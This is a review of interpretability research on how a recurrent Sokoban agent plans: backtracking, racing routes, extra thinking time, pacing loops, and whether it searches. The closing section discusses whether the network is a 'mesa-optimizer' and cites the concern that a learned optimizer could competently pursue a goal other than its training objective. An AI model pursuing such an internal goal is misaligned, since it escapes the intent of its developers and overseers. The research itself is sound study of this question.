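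FAR.AI had seen something similar in a simpler network, described in the Alignment Forum post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. This convolutional network spreads negative values from the dead ends of a maze. At a junction, it passes on a negative value if every branch that has reached the junction is negative, and a positive value if one is positive. This procedure is guaranteed to work because the mazes contained no loops. According to the post, the research on the Sokoban network started with this work in February 2023.

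### Removing the effect of a wall

The main example of backtracking in the Sokoban network comes from a 20x20 level, where the routes are long enough to follow. The researchers labeled three of its squares D1, D2 and D3.

One route grew forward from the box and another backward from the target. At D1, the backward route could continue upward (a box would come down to D1's lower neighbour) or turn left (a box would arrive from the left). The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so "down" beat "right" at D1 and the route continued upward. At D2 it hit a wall, turned, and continued in the long-term box-right channel L2H9 until it hit another wall at D3.

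The output gate of L2H9 is strongly negative on wall squares such as D3. By the sixth step, this had produced a negative activation at D3, which moved back toward D2. The forward kernel carried it because the route had grown opposite to the direction the box would move. The dominant "down" at D1 weakened and "right" became active in its place. By the tenth step, the backward route had followed this new branch and joined the route from the box, giving a correct solution.

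The researchers then reran the level and changed only the activations on the wall squares near D3, replacing them with their absolute values, so that −0.6, for example, would become 0.6. The network no longer backed out of the dead end. By the tenth step it had planned a route to the right, through the wall.

The published picture shows a plan that does not account for the wall, and the agent could not carry out that plan. The slides describe this result as the agent itself ignoring the wall.

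To test the claim beyond one level, Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases from 512 levels. In each case, a square next to a planned move had a negative activation in the same path channel, and the planned move then lost more than half of its activation in a single step. They made the negative value positive, as before, and counted the edit as a success if the planned move's activation no longer fell.

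| Channels | Success rate, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

The activation had fallen in all of these cases without the edit, so even 48.9% is a large effect. The researchers explain the difference by noting that the network also uses negative values in short-term channels for other purposes. Some arise when one direction suppresses another through winner-takes-all competition, and others come from rules of thumb for avoiding deadlocks. In such cases, a planned move may fade because of a competing direction at its own square, and changing the sign of a neighbouring value leaves that competitor in place. Long-term channels do not take part in the competition, so a negative value there is more likely to come from a failed route. The researchers expect the short-term figure to rise if cases with these other causes are removed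 from the sample.

Another possible reason is that the network also deletes each move from the plan once the agent has made it, and these deletions should be more common in the short-term channels. The sample's two conditions do not exclude planned pushes that disappear this way, even though these pushes have not been backtracked.

The long-term result is good evidence that a neighbouring negative value can suppress a planned move's activation in ordinary play, but it may overstate how often the negative value is the whole cause. Replacing −0.6 with 0.6 removes a negative influence and also adds a positive one, which the extension kernels pass on to the planned move. Setting the value to zero would test the effect of only removing the negative influence. If the planned move still kept its activation, the negative value must have been removing it.

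### Racing two half-written routes

The agent usually pushes boxes along short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network keeps whichever valid route it completes first, without ever comparing lengths. In normal play, the first route completed is nearly always the shortest, because all routes start to grow at about the same time and at about the same speed.

The researchers separated the two rules by writing partly finished routes into the network's state before the first step. Their level has one box and one target, connected by a left route of 13 squares and a right route of 7.

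| Squares missing from the left route (length 13) | Squares missing from the right route (length 7) | Route the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | right |

When both routes were two squares short of the target, both reached it, and winner-takes-all then removed the shorter one. A network that compared lengths should have kept the shorter route, which saves six pushes. The longer left route won because it had a higher activation when it reached the target. The researchers attribute this higher activation to the linear extension kernels.

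The right route won when three squares were missing on the left and two on the right. The route lengths were the same as before, so the only difference was that the left route now had more squares missing. A one-square lead was enough to outweigh whatever had made the left route stronger in the first test.

The researchers conclude that the network tends to select the valid plan that is closer to completion, even when another is shorter. It usually selects short routes because of how it builds them. If each end grows by one square per update, a 7-square route that starts empty is complete after about four updates and a 13-square route after about seven. By then, the winner-takes-all mechanism has usually selected the shorter route.

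The evidence is two runs in a single level, and the two routes differ in shape as well as length. A route that ends in a straight stretch relies on the linear kernels, which are stronger than the turn kernels used by a route that ends in a corner. Swapping the shapes would show whether the network chose the left route in the first test only because of its final squares. The answer matters little for the main conclusion, because if the network selected routes only by length, the shape of the last two squares should not have determined its choice.

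A race between box routes also leaves out the agent's walking, which can make a route with many corners slow even if the box crosses few squares. The weak turn kernels may partly compensate by putting routes with corners at a disadvantage.

If the agent follows the first route it completes, that route should be hard to displace. This is compatible with the nearly empty level described earlier, where the agent dropped a detour as soon as the researchers stopped forcing it. Those edits changed only the box's next push and did not write a complete alternative route, so the shorter route did not have to displace one.

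### Running the network on larger boards

If the network builds routes by repeating the same local operations, it should be able to build them on boards larger than the 10x10 ones it trained on. The convolutional layers can process a grid of any size, but the original output layers can't, because they flatten the grid into a list of fixed length.

In the earlier FAR.AI study, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layers with the small probe described with the next-action channels, leaving the recurrent layers unchanged. Linear probes first predict the agent's next move separately at every position of the third layer. A second stage then combines these predictions into one choice, using their average, their maximum and the share of positions with a positive output. The researchers fitted the weights of this second stage on 3,000 Boxoban levels so that its choices would match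 those of the original output layers. The two agreed in 83% of cases on these levels, slightly more often than on the medium validation levels.

The researchers tested the modified network on Sokoban levels compiled by Borgar Porsteinsson, allowing up to 1,000 steps on the large levels instead of the usual 120.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |
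| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |

One of the solved levels measures 13x17 squares. In each part of the collection, the largest level the network solved had three to four times the area of its training levels and three to four times as many boxes.

The recurrent layers can therefore plan on boards that the full network could not take as input. These figures do not separate the several possible causes of the low success rates. The network already fails more than half of the levels within its original limits, so many of these levels are difficult for reasons other than size. The replacement output layers also add errors, although many of the differences between their outputs and those of the original layers are probably harmless choices between equally good steps.

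The researchers isolated the effect of size with simpler zig-zag levels, in which a long path runs back and forth through parallel alleys. These levels require little ingenuity and are easy to enlarge by adding and lengthening alleys. The network solved them at every size up to 15x15 and failed from 16x16 upward, however many thinking steps it received. Size also limits it on the 20x20 level with the dead end, which it solves as published but not in 30x30 and 40x40 versions.

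### Strengthening the recurrent weights

Taufeeque and colleagues found the reason when they displayed the box-movement channels on the 40x40 version. The routes started normally at the box and the target, but their activations faded with distance and died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training never required stronger kernels, because boxes and targets were never far apart.

Suppose that each extension passes on 80% of the activation at the previous square. After 15 squares, the signal has fallen to

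$$0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$$

of its original strength. More time does not help, because each new square settles at 80% of the one before it, no matter how often the network repeats the calculation. This fits the failure of extra thinking steps on the larger zig-zag levels.

To remedy this, the researchers made each extension pass on more by multiplying the network's recurrent weights by a single constant, without retraining. Each layer uses these weights to read its own hidden state and that of the layer below. The next table applies the two constants from their paper to the invented figure of 80%.

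| Weights multiplied by | Share passed on per square | Strength after 15 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 5.5 |

The last value could not occur in the real network, where tanh keeps activations between −1 and 1, but it shows how sensitive long routes are to a small change in the weights. At 1.2 a route fades slowly as it grows, while at 1.4 it gets stronger, as would any stray piece of a route that should have faded.

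With a factor of 1.2, the network solved the 16x16 zig-zag level and similar levels up to 25x25. On the 40x40 level, the strengthened routes travelled much farther without fading, and the agent was halfway through its solution after 100 steps.

The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved the 40x40 level, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck with 1.4. The illustration above makes the appendix more plausible, since too large a factor could preserve bad routes along with good ones, but the calculation depends on the invented 80% and cannot settle the question. For the zig-zag result, the paper gives only 1.2.

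Both versions support the explanation that the original network failed because its routes faded. The researchers predicted from the weights that stronger recurrent connections would carry a plan farther, and the network then solved levels on which it had always failed. This test is less selective than cutting the links between two directions, because it strengthens all the recurrent weights at once, including the extension kernels, the links used for winner-takes-all, and many others whose purpose is unknown. Scaling only the extension kernels would test whether they are enough to extend the network's reach.

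## What extra thinking time does to the plan

DRC(3,3) completes only nine layer updates before its first move, so it often starts moving while its planned routes are still short or disconnected. Researchers can delay that move by adding thinking steps, each of which runs the network for three more ticks while the board stays the same.

### The gain in solved levels

Guez and colleagues gave five trained DRC networks up to ten thinking steps and tested each on the same 5,000 medium levels. The solve rate rose by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM, which has memory but no grid layout, did not improve, so extra passes through a recurrent network are not enough by themselves.

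Later papers quote a more exact gain of 4.7%, sometimes for six thinking steps and sometimes for ten. The original account of the experiment gives only the rounded figure. Taufeeque and colleagues credit the 4.7% to Guez's team, but it probably comes from FAR.AI's own agent, because it almost matches their breakdown of what six thinking steps changed:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
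|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without thinking | 6.87% |
| Failed, but solved without thinking | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

These shares imply that the agent solves 76.6% of levels without extra thinking time, its usual rate on the medium validation levels, and 81.3% with it. The gain is about 4.6 percentage points, or 6% more levels solved.

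The agent solved some levels only with extra thinking time and others only without it, and the first group was three times as large. Thinking also shortened many solutions. Of the levels the agent solved both times, a quarter had a higher return after thinking and 7% had a lower one. The comparison evidently does not penalize the agent for waiting, since otherwise so many returns could not have stayed the same.

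The researchers describe three example levels. In the first, which the agent solves only with extra thinking time, the unaided agent pushes one box a square to the right, then blocks a third box while trying to bring a second to its target. After six thinking steps, it pushes the second box first, which leaves room for all the others. In the second level, which the agent solves faster after thinking, the unaided agent walks back and forth several times before touching a box, while the agent with thinking time goes straight to the right one. In the third, which the agent solves more slowly after thinking, it starts with a box it should have left for later and has to walk back for the others.

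The solve rate of FAR.AI's agent drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. The researchers also tried 2 to 128 thinking steps on the Porsteinsson levels, many of which are larger than the training boards. Most collections gained a little from two to four steps, with no further gain from more. In a collection of small levels made for children, for example, two thinking steps raised the number of solved levels from 53 to 57 out of 61. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers report the best result from several numbers of thinking steps for each collection. The effect also varies widely between levels. The agent solved one level only after 128 thinking steps, and solved another with up to 16 but not with 32 or more.

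The researchers do not explain the decline. Perhaps the network was seldom given the same board for so long in training, and so never learned to preserve a finished plan. Bush and colleagues observed something similar when they ran their network on boards with no agent. The network connected boxes to targets as usual, but in some of these levels the whole plan disappeared after many more steps.

### The plan during the wait

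To follow the plan during the wait, Bush and colleagues made their agent take five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied 1x1 probes after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 score rose with the number of ticks in all three layers, for both agent direction and box direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in FAR.AI's agent with their box-direction probe. They also measured the plan's length in two ways, by adding up the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes and by counting all squares with a predicted direction. Both numbers grew over the thinking steps. The F1 score started low and improved quickly, including between the ticks of a single step.

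However, the F1 score compares the plan with what the agent later does, not with a correct solution, and this affects the scores at early ticks. For example, an agent might fail a level without thinking steps but solve it after five. When the researchers first read the plan, the network has processed the same board for three ticks in both runs, so the plan is identical. This bad plan gets a high score in the run without thinking, because the agent carries it out, and a low score in the run with thinking, because the agent later does something else.

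A rising F1 score shows that the stored plan is getting closer to what the agent eventually does. The solve rate is needed to show that this behaviour is also better. Plan length can't show this either, because a longer route can still be wrong. The three measures together are much stronger evidence than any one alone, because the plans become longer and more predictive during the same extra thinking time that lets the agent solve more levels.

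### Longer corridors need more thinking

If the network builds routes square by square, longer routes should need more time. Bush and colleagues tested this with corridor levels. As in the Cutoff levels described earlier, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks the way to the second box. The researchers made four versions of each level that differ only in corridor length, which is 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares. The agent starts next to the first box, so its first move can lose the level.

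The table shows how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels, and how many ticks the network had completed before the agent moved.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 3 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 6 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 9 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 12 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4, but the set contains no corridors of that length.)

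The agent needed about one more thinking step for every four extra squares, which is well within the convolutions' limit of nine squares per step. The figures are coarse because the researchers could add time only in whole steps, and all the levels come from a few handmade designs. But the comparison is unusually clean, since the levels differ only in corridor length.

In five levels with 14-square corridors, the decoded plans show how extra thinking time lets the agent correct a mistake. At the third tick, the agent plans to step straight into the first box and push it onto the target. Over the following steps, its planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, it includes a step onto the square that the box was going to occupy. The plan for the first box then changes, and the agent pushes the box aside. The agent lost all five levels without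 thinking and solved them all after five thinking steps.

This growth is also why a short wait can be enough. The network can start moving before it has a complete solution, as long as the distant part of the plan has reached the place where the first irreversible push would happen.

### Placing the first box too early

Ordinary levels show a similar effect on behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues selected the levels that FAR.AI's agent failed with no thinking steps but solved after six, and recorded when the agent put each box on a target. Without the extra time, it placed the first box about four steps too early, which was also much earlier than its average over all levels.

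The researchers conclude that extra thinking time makes the agent less greedy. Without it, the agent takes a quick reward for the first box and accidentally makes the level unsolvable, while the agent that has waited gives up that quick reward to solve the whole level.

The selection of levels limits this conclusion. In this group, every run without thinking fails and every run with thinking succeeds. The four-step difference therefore describes how the agent's failures differ from its successes on the same levels, not how much thinking delays placing a box in general.

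Even without forced thinking, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. The researchers infer that thinking gives the network time to form a fuller solution, as well as preventing a disastrous opening move. But an early push can still ruin a level before any box reaches a target. In the rescued level above, the trouble began when the agent pushed a box one square.

### No match with the effort of an A* search

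Some levels are harder than others for any solver, so thinking time might simply follow the general difficulty of a level. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues compared it with the work that a standard search program, A*, needs to find the shortest solution. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest value of

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s), \qquad h(s) = \sum_{\text{boxes } b} \min_{\text{targets } t} \left( |x_b - x_t| + |y_b - y_t| \right)$$

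Here *g* is the number of moves made so far, and *h* estimates the remaining work by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A* "expands" one node each time it continues from a position. The program took from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level.

The paper's main text reports no correlation between the number of nodes A* expands and the number of thinking steps the agent needs, though the caption of the supporting figure mentions a weak one toward the end of the range. The researchers take the lack of correlation as a sign that the network works differently from A*.

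It makes sense that the two measures differ. A* expands many nodes when its estimate is misleading. If a box is two squares from a target but a wall is between them, *h* is 2 even if the detour takes twelve moves, and A* first has to try every position that seems to lead to a shorter solution. It must also examine many combinations of box positions one at a time. The network extends all its routes in parallel, so its thinking time should depend more on how long a route has to be. This agrees with the researchers' finding that levels which need more thinking have longer optimal solutions. The comparison rules out a close match with this A* program, but the network may still use some other kind of search.

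### Pacing at the start of a level

FAR.AI's agent also seems to gain thinking time on its own by pacing in loops, as the smaller DRC(1,1) does. Each step of a loop gives the network three more ticks without moving any boxes.

A four-step loop incurs 0.4 points in penalties, and the discount makes every later reward worth about 11% less. Two billion steps of training should have removed this habit unless it makes up for this by letting the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail. The agent has no action for standing still, although it could also wait by walking into a wall.

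On the medium validation levels, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 loops after merging overlapping ones. Most began within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete and a wrong push can do the most harm.

They then checked the plans during the loops. Because plans generally improve as an episode goes on, they paired every step in a loop with a step outside a loop at the same point in another episode. The table shows the results for the hard levels.

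| Measure | In loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| Box-direction F1 at the start | 51.13% ± 1.52 | 68.13% ± 1.45 |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 ± 0.15 points | 0.60 ± 0.15 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

On the medium levels the gains in F1 were 1.40 points per step in loops and 0.84 outside them.

The difference at the start is the most informative result because it shows that the agent paces when its plan is poor, as expected if pacing serves to gain time. Pacing moves no boxes, so the correct box-direction labels stay the same throughout the loop, and any change in the score must come from the network's state.

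The faster improvement adds less than it appears to. A plan that scores 51% has more left to correct than one that scores 68%. If the gain per step is expressed as a share of the distance to a perfect score, it is about 2% in both cases:

$$\frac{0.96}{100 - 51.13} \approx 0.020, \qquad \frac{0.60}{100 - 68.13} \approx 0.019$$

This is what one would expect from the network's design, because the network performs the same number of updates per step whether or not the agent is pacing. Walking in a loop only delays the first push until the plan is further along, without making the network plan faster.

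### Replacing the loops with waiting

If the agent paces to gain time, extra thinking time should make the loops unnecessary. This fits the result mentioned earlier, that six thinking steps reduced loops in the first five moves by about 75%.

In a more precise test, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the agent just before it started a loop of *N* steps and gave it *N* thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of the levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps on the same route it had taken after the original loop. The median solution for an unfiltered level is 30 steps long, so thinking time often replaced the loop without visibly changing what the agent did next.

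With 60% agreement, the routes still differed on many levels. Some of these differences may be harmless, because two equally good routes still count as different. It would also help to know the agreement rate with fewer than *N* thinking steps, because if it were just as high, the length of the loop would matter little.

Both experiments also fit another explanation, in which the loops are a by-product of changing plans. The agent may set off toward one box, switch to a better plan after two steps and walk back. The agent behaved like this in FAR.AI's handmade level with two equally good paths. Thinking steps would remove such loops because the plan would settle before the agent set off. The loops would still give the network more time to plan, but training may not have favoured them for that reason.

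A probe for pacing provides little evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Its F1 score was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting "yes", and the researchers conclude that the network probably does not represent whether it is in a loop. But they excluded the first five steps of each episode, when most loops begin, from the probe data. A network could also learn to delay without representing that it is doing so.

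### Retraining with a cheaper wait

Another experiment tests more directly whether training favours delay. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with a fifth action, "wait", which leaves the agent where it is. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, and the penalty for a wait was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks for each wait penalty.

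If the network paces to gain thinking time, it should switch to waiting when waiting carries a smaller penalty, whereas it has less reason to switch if it walks back because its plan has changed. The researchers counted the steps spent in loops, including waits. They excluded steps after the last box placement of an episode, because the agent circles until the time limit once it has lost a level.

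The agents waited more often as the penalty for waiting fell, while the total number of steps spent in loops and waits stayed roughly constant or decreased slightly, so waiting replaced much of the walking in loops. This is the best evidence that the delay itself is useful, because the agents took a penalized action that only lets time pass.

The constant total is more surprising than the researchers suggest. They expected it because every step still carries a penalty, but a smaller penalty could also have led the agents to take more time. It did not, perhaps because a plan needs a certain amount of time and waiting longer adds little.

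The researchers also write that performance stayed similar, although the solve rate on the medium validation levels ranged from 70% to 60%. This ten-point difference is large, more than twice the gain from six thinking steps. FAR.AI's main network, trained without a "wait" action, solved 66.6% of these levels after 500 million training steps and 70.4% after a billion, so a network that solves 60% after 800 million is clearly behind.

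The researchers' argument depends on comparing agents that differ only in the penalty for waiting. If the networks with the smallest penalty also have the lower solve rates, they plan less well, and a weaker planner may loop or hesitate for other reasons. The total could then stay constant because two changes happen to cancel out. The shift from walking to waiting would still be real, but the constant total would be weaker evidence that each wait replaces a loop.

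### When the benefit appears in training

Both groups also examined when during training their agents begin to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each saved version, because a label such as box direction depends on how the agent behaves at that stage. They also gave each version five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels and counted the additional levels it solved.

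For all three layers, versions with high probe scores gained much more from extra thinking time than versions with low scores, which gained little. The rise in F1 between the first and fifteenth ticks of the wait appeared early in training, at about the same point as the gain in solved levels. After 50 million steps, the probe scores were still somewhat below those of the finished agent.

The researchers treat this as evidence that the agent uses the stored directions to plan. On its own, this evidence is fairly weak, because almost every ability of a network improves early in training, and two abilities that improve at the same time need not depend on each other. The edits to the plan are a much better test of whether the agent uses these directions to plan.

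Their count of additional levels also includes only those that the agent fails without extra thinking time and solves with it. It does not subtract the levels that the agent solves without the extra time but fails with it. For FAR.AI's finished agent, this method would give 6.9% instead of 4.6%.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the gain from thinking by subtracting the solve rate without thinking from the rate with eight thinking steps, so the gain is net of levels solved only without thinking. Most of it was present after 70 million training steps. In their later study of the channels, FAR.AI's researchers report that the winner-takes-all competition between directions appeared at about 19 million training steps.

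| What appears | Agent | Training steps | Share of all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | FAR.AI | about 19 million | 1% |
| Most of the rise in probe scores | Cambridge | within 50 million | 20% |
| Most of the gain from thinking | FAR.AI | within 70 million | 3.5% |
| End of the growth in that gain | FAR.AI | about 200 million | 10% |

The agents learned these abilities after a similar number of steps, even though FAR.AI trained its agent for eight times as long. The table does not establish a strict order, because the 50 and 70 million figures are upper limits and come from different networks.

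After about 200 million training steps, the gain from thinking stayed constant on the hard levels and slowly shrank on the medium ones. The FAR.AI researchers speculate that the network got better at judging when to think on medium levels, so forcing it to wait helped less. The gain may also have shrunk simply because there were fewer failures left to fix, since the agent failed 52% of the medium levels after 100 million steps but only 23% at the end of training.

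## Whether the agent searches or refines one plan

When a plan improves with thinking time, the network may be building several plans and keeping the best, or correcting mistakes in a single plan. Bush and colleagues conclude that their agent searches, using a method that resembles parallel bidirectional search. In a 2024 paper, FAR.AI's researchers concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not. In 2025, four of that paper's seven authors argued that the same network does search, and called it a "mesa-optimizer", a term for a learned system that pursues a goal of its own.

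FAR.AI's papers disagree with each other, so the dispute is not only between the two groups. The May 2025 revision of the 2024 paper still contains the denial. The dispute is partly about definitions and partly about evidence that the later study added.

### What counts as planning and what counts as search

In place of the explicit model that many definitions of planning require, Bush and colleagues ask only that the agent predict the consequences of its future actions, by any method. In their account, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

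- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues separate having a plan from searching for one. Let *z* be the network's state at step *t*, and let *s* and *a* be the state of the game and the agent's action at a later step *k*. The network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, can predict the later actions:

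$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

The prediction must also remain accurate after a researcher changes *z*. This definition does not require the network to consider alternatives, so a network that had memorised one route per level could satisfy it.

Search requires the network to generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the network may judge them by rules of thumb without working out the exact positions they lead to.

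If a network drafts a route that runs into a wall, detects the problem and redraws the end of the route, Bush and colleagues could call this planning. It would not be search under FAR.AI's definition, because the network never had a second plan to compare with the first. A network that developed two routes at the same time and kept the better one could satisfy both definitions. The dispute therefore depends on whether the network holds alternative plans at the same time and chooses between them by estimating where they lead.

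### Signs that the network evaluates its plans

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans starts with pictures of decoded plans. In one level, the box arrows first follow an obvious route that turns out to be impossible, then disappear and reappear along a longer route that works. In another, the network changes which target it plans to use for the leftmost box. The researchers describe both cases as the agent forming a naive plan, evaluating it and adapting it.

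The pictures show that the plan improved, but we can only infer from this that the agent evaluated it. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive" and rely on their edits for firmer evidence. Most of those edits, however, test the third condition, whether the plans influence behaviour, and an agent could follow its stored plan without ever having evaluated it.

The Agent-Only edits in the Cutoff levels come closer to testing whether the network evaluates its plan, because the network seems to have detected a conflict between two parts of it.

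FAR.AI's later work on dead ends traces the abandoned routes to negative activations that spread back from walls. These activations predict consequences in a minimal sense. They indicate that a box cannot pass, but the network need not work out what the board would look like if the box tried. Bush and colleagues accept any method of prediction, so this evidence supports their second condition reasonably well for blocked routes. It supports the condition less well for consequences that involve the whole level, such as one box making another impossible to deliver.

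The network also formed plans on example boards unlike any in its training. Some had extra boxes and targets, some had no agent, and in others walls appeared or disappeared during play.

The network connects boxes to targets even on boards without an agent, so the box routes can't be only a forecast of moves worked out from the agent's position. A box can move only if the agent can get behind it, so without an agent every planned push is impossible. The network therefore doesn't fully check whether its planned pushes can be made. On some of these boards whole plans also disappear, which is hard to explain as evaluation because nothing there had changed to make the plans worse.

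The levels with changing walls are harder to interpret. Walls never move in training, so the network cannot have memorised how to respond. However, it receives the board afresh at every tick, so its routes would react to a new wall even if it never compared plans. Removing a wall is potentially more informative than adding one. A new wall makes the current route fail, but removing a wall may open a better route while the old one still works, and for the network to switch, something would have to favour the new route.

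### The search for a value

If a network compares plans, it should store some estimate of how good each one is. FAR.AI's researchers looked for such estimates in their 2024 study by training probes to predict the network's own value estimate, the output of a part called the critic. They scored each probe by the share of the variation in the critic's value *v* that its predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (v - \hat{v})^2}{\sum (v - \bar{v})^2}$$

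Here *v̂* is the probe's prediction and *v̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 100%, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0%. The ranges below cover the layers.

| What the probe reads | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| A layer's activations over the whole board | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| The average of those activations over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| The activations at a single square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

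The first result is unsurprising, because the critic computes its value from the third layer's activations. The second is more informative, because the probe performs almost as well even after averaging reduces 6,400 numbers to 64 and discards all information about location. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe is probably counting, indirectly, how many squares the agent still has to step on.

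A position's value depends mainly on how long the solution takes. After discounting, the 10 points for solving a level are worth about 7.4 when the solution is ten steps away but only 2.2 at fifty. A network that stores its remaining route as active squares can therefore estimate the value by counting those squares, without comparing any plans.

If the network were comparing two routes, the single-square probes might have given higher values for the squares of one route than for those of the other. The researchers looked for this pattern and did not find it. This and the lack of correlation with A* are their main evidence that the network does not search. They add that it may search with a different heuristic, and that their remaining results are compatible with either view.

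Low confidence is appropriate because the value probes were poorly suited to finding competing plans. The critic produces one number for the whole board, so every square had the same label at a given moment. Training therefore pushed the probes to give every square the same value, whichever route it belonged to. A better label would be the return the agent receives when researchers force it along a particular route. A probe trained on these labels could learn to give different values to two routes on the same board.

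The researchers had also found no sign of several plans existing at once. In one level, their box-direction probe first showed the fourth box going down and right, and later showed a different route. They count this as some evidence that the network considers more than one plan, but only one at a time.

The direction probe limits the conclusion here too, because it shows only the stronger route when two leave the same square. The individual channels can show both, and did so in the later test with two equally good routes. This removes one of the two reasons for denying that the network searches. The remaining question is whether it chooses between the routes by their value.

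### The case for a transition model and a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list four components that a search algorithm needs and look for a counterpart of each in the network. The table compares A* with the closest matches they found.

| Component | In A* | In FAR.AI's network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Positions of the agent and all boxes together | Routes for individual boxes, spread over the board |
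| Transition model | Rules that give the result of each move | Plan-extension kernels and the signals that stop them |
| Rule for what to extend next | Lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance left | All routes at once, with straight lines favoured over turns |
| Value of a finished plan | Length of the path | Strength of the path-channel activations |

The kernels and stopping signals encode how a pushed box can move, and the network uses them to extend a route before the agent moves. This is good evidence that the network contains part of a transition model.

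After each push, a complete model of Sokoban would return a new board on which the box's old square is free and its new square is blocked for everything else. The kernels instead extend one box's route at a time, and the researchers write that the network has no unified representation of the state and handles each box separately.

They also note that the network deletes completed moves from its plan. This adds little to the case, because the new picture of the board triggers the deletion, and a network could react to a change this way without being able to predict one.

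A planner that treats its goals separately can fail, as in a handmade level in the 2024 paper where the agent tries indefinitely to bring two different boxes to the same target. The researchers call this "Sussman's anomaly", after a planning problem from the 1970s named for the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Programs that pursue the problem's two goals one at a time fail because achieving one means undoing the other. A planner that evaluated the whole position would find that one target cannot hold two boxes. Bush and colleagues' example shows that a DRC agent can sometimes change which target it assigns to a box. The two results come from different agents and levels, and neither indicates how often assignments succeed or fail.

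The claim about value is more difficult. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state *s* is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

Path-channel activations behave like such a value because they carry information about failure along a route and determine which route the network keeps. They also give the network a simple way to apply other rules of thumb, since adding activation to a route makes the network more likely to choose it.

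In the network, the activation at each square depends on its neighbours' activations, which depend on it in turn. The researchers describe a plan's effective value as the resulting equilibrium. Each layer also holds its own version of the plan and its values, whereas a conventional program stores a plan's score in one place and looks it up when it has to choose.

Activation strength does not measure expected reward. In the test with half-written routes, the network kept a route of 13 pushes over one of 7 when both had two squares missing. The six extra pushes add at least 0.6 points in step penalties and reduce every later reward by about 17%. If both routes required the same amount of walking, a true value function would have ranked the shorter one higher.

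The researchers accept this and write that the values in the path channels do not capture a plan's length "at all". Two runs in one level are too little evidence for so strong a claim. On very large boards, activations do fade as a route gets longer, which resembles a discount. But this fading stops the network from completing its routes, so it does not help the network choose the shorter of two complete ones.

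The network does seem to have information about length elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the critic computes its estimate by counting active squares in the path channels, which agrees with the earlier result from averaged activations. If so, the network can estimate how long its current plan will take but does not use that estimate to choose between routes. The critic does not directly affect the choice of moves during play, because the agent acts on a separate set of scores.

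The later findings make it hard to maintain that the network does not search at all under FAR.AI's own 2024 definition. The network grows several partial routes for a box, drops those that fail and keeps the strongest. It is less clear that it evaluates predicted outcomes, as the definition requires. A route's activation strength reflects its feasibility and progress, meaning whether it is blocked and how far it has got. The process is a search if these count as a rough value, but only a competition between routes if evaluation requires an estimate of reward.

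### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for an optimizer produced by training. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. They worried that a mesa-optimizer's internal objective might differ from the one used in training, so that the system could competently pursue the wrong goal.

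Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI describe a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They note that no examples existed when the term was introduced. Johannes von Oswald and others later argued that transformers, the networks behind language models, carry out linear regression on the examples in their input and so optimize an objective internally. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this is hardly the behaviour of an agent. They present the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer that is an agent, citing its planning process and learned value function.

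The network clearly meets one part of the stricter definition, because it learned its planning process in training and nobody designed it. It meets the internal search requirement to the limited extent described above, for the routes of individual boxes. It also selects by a score, if activation strength counts as one.

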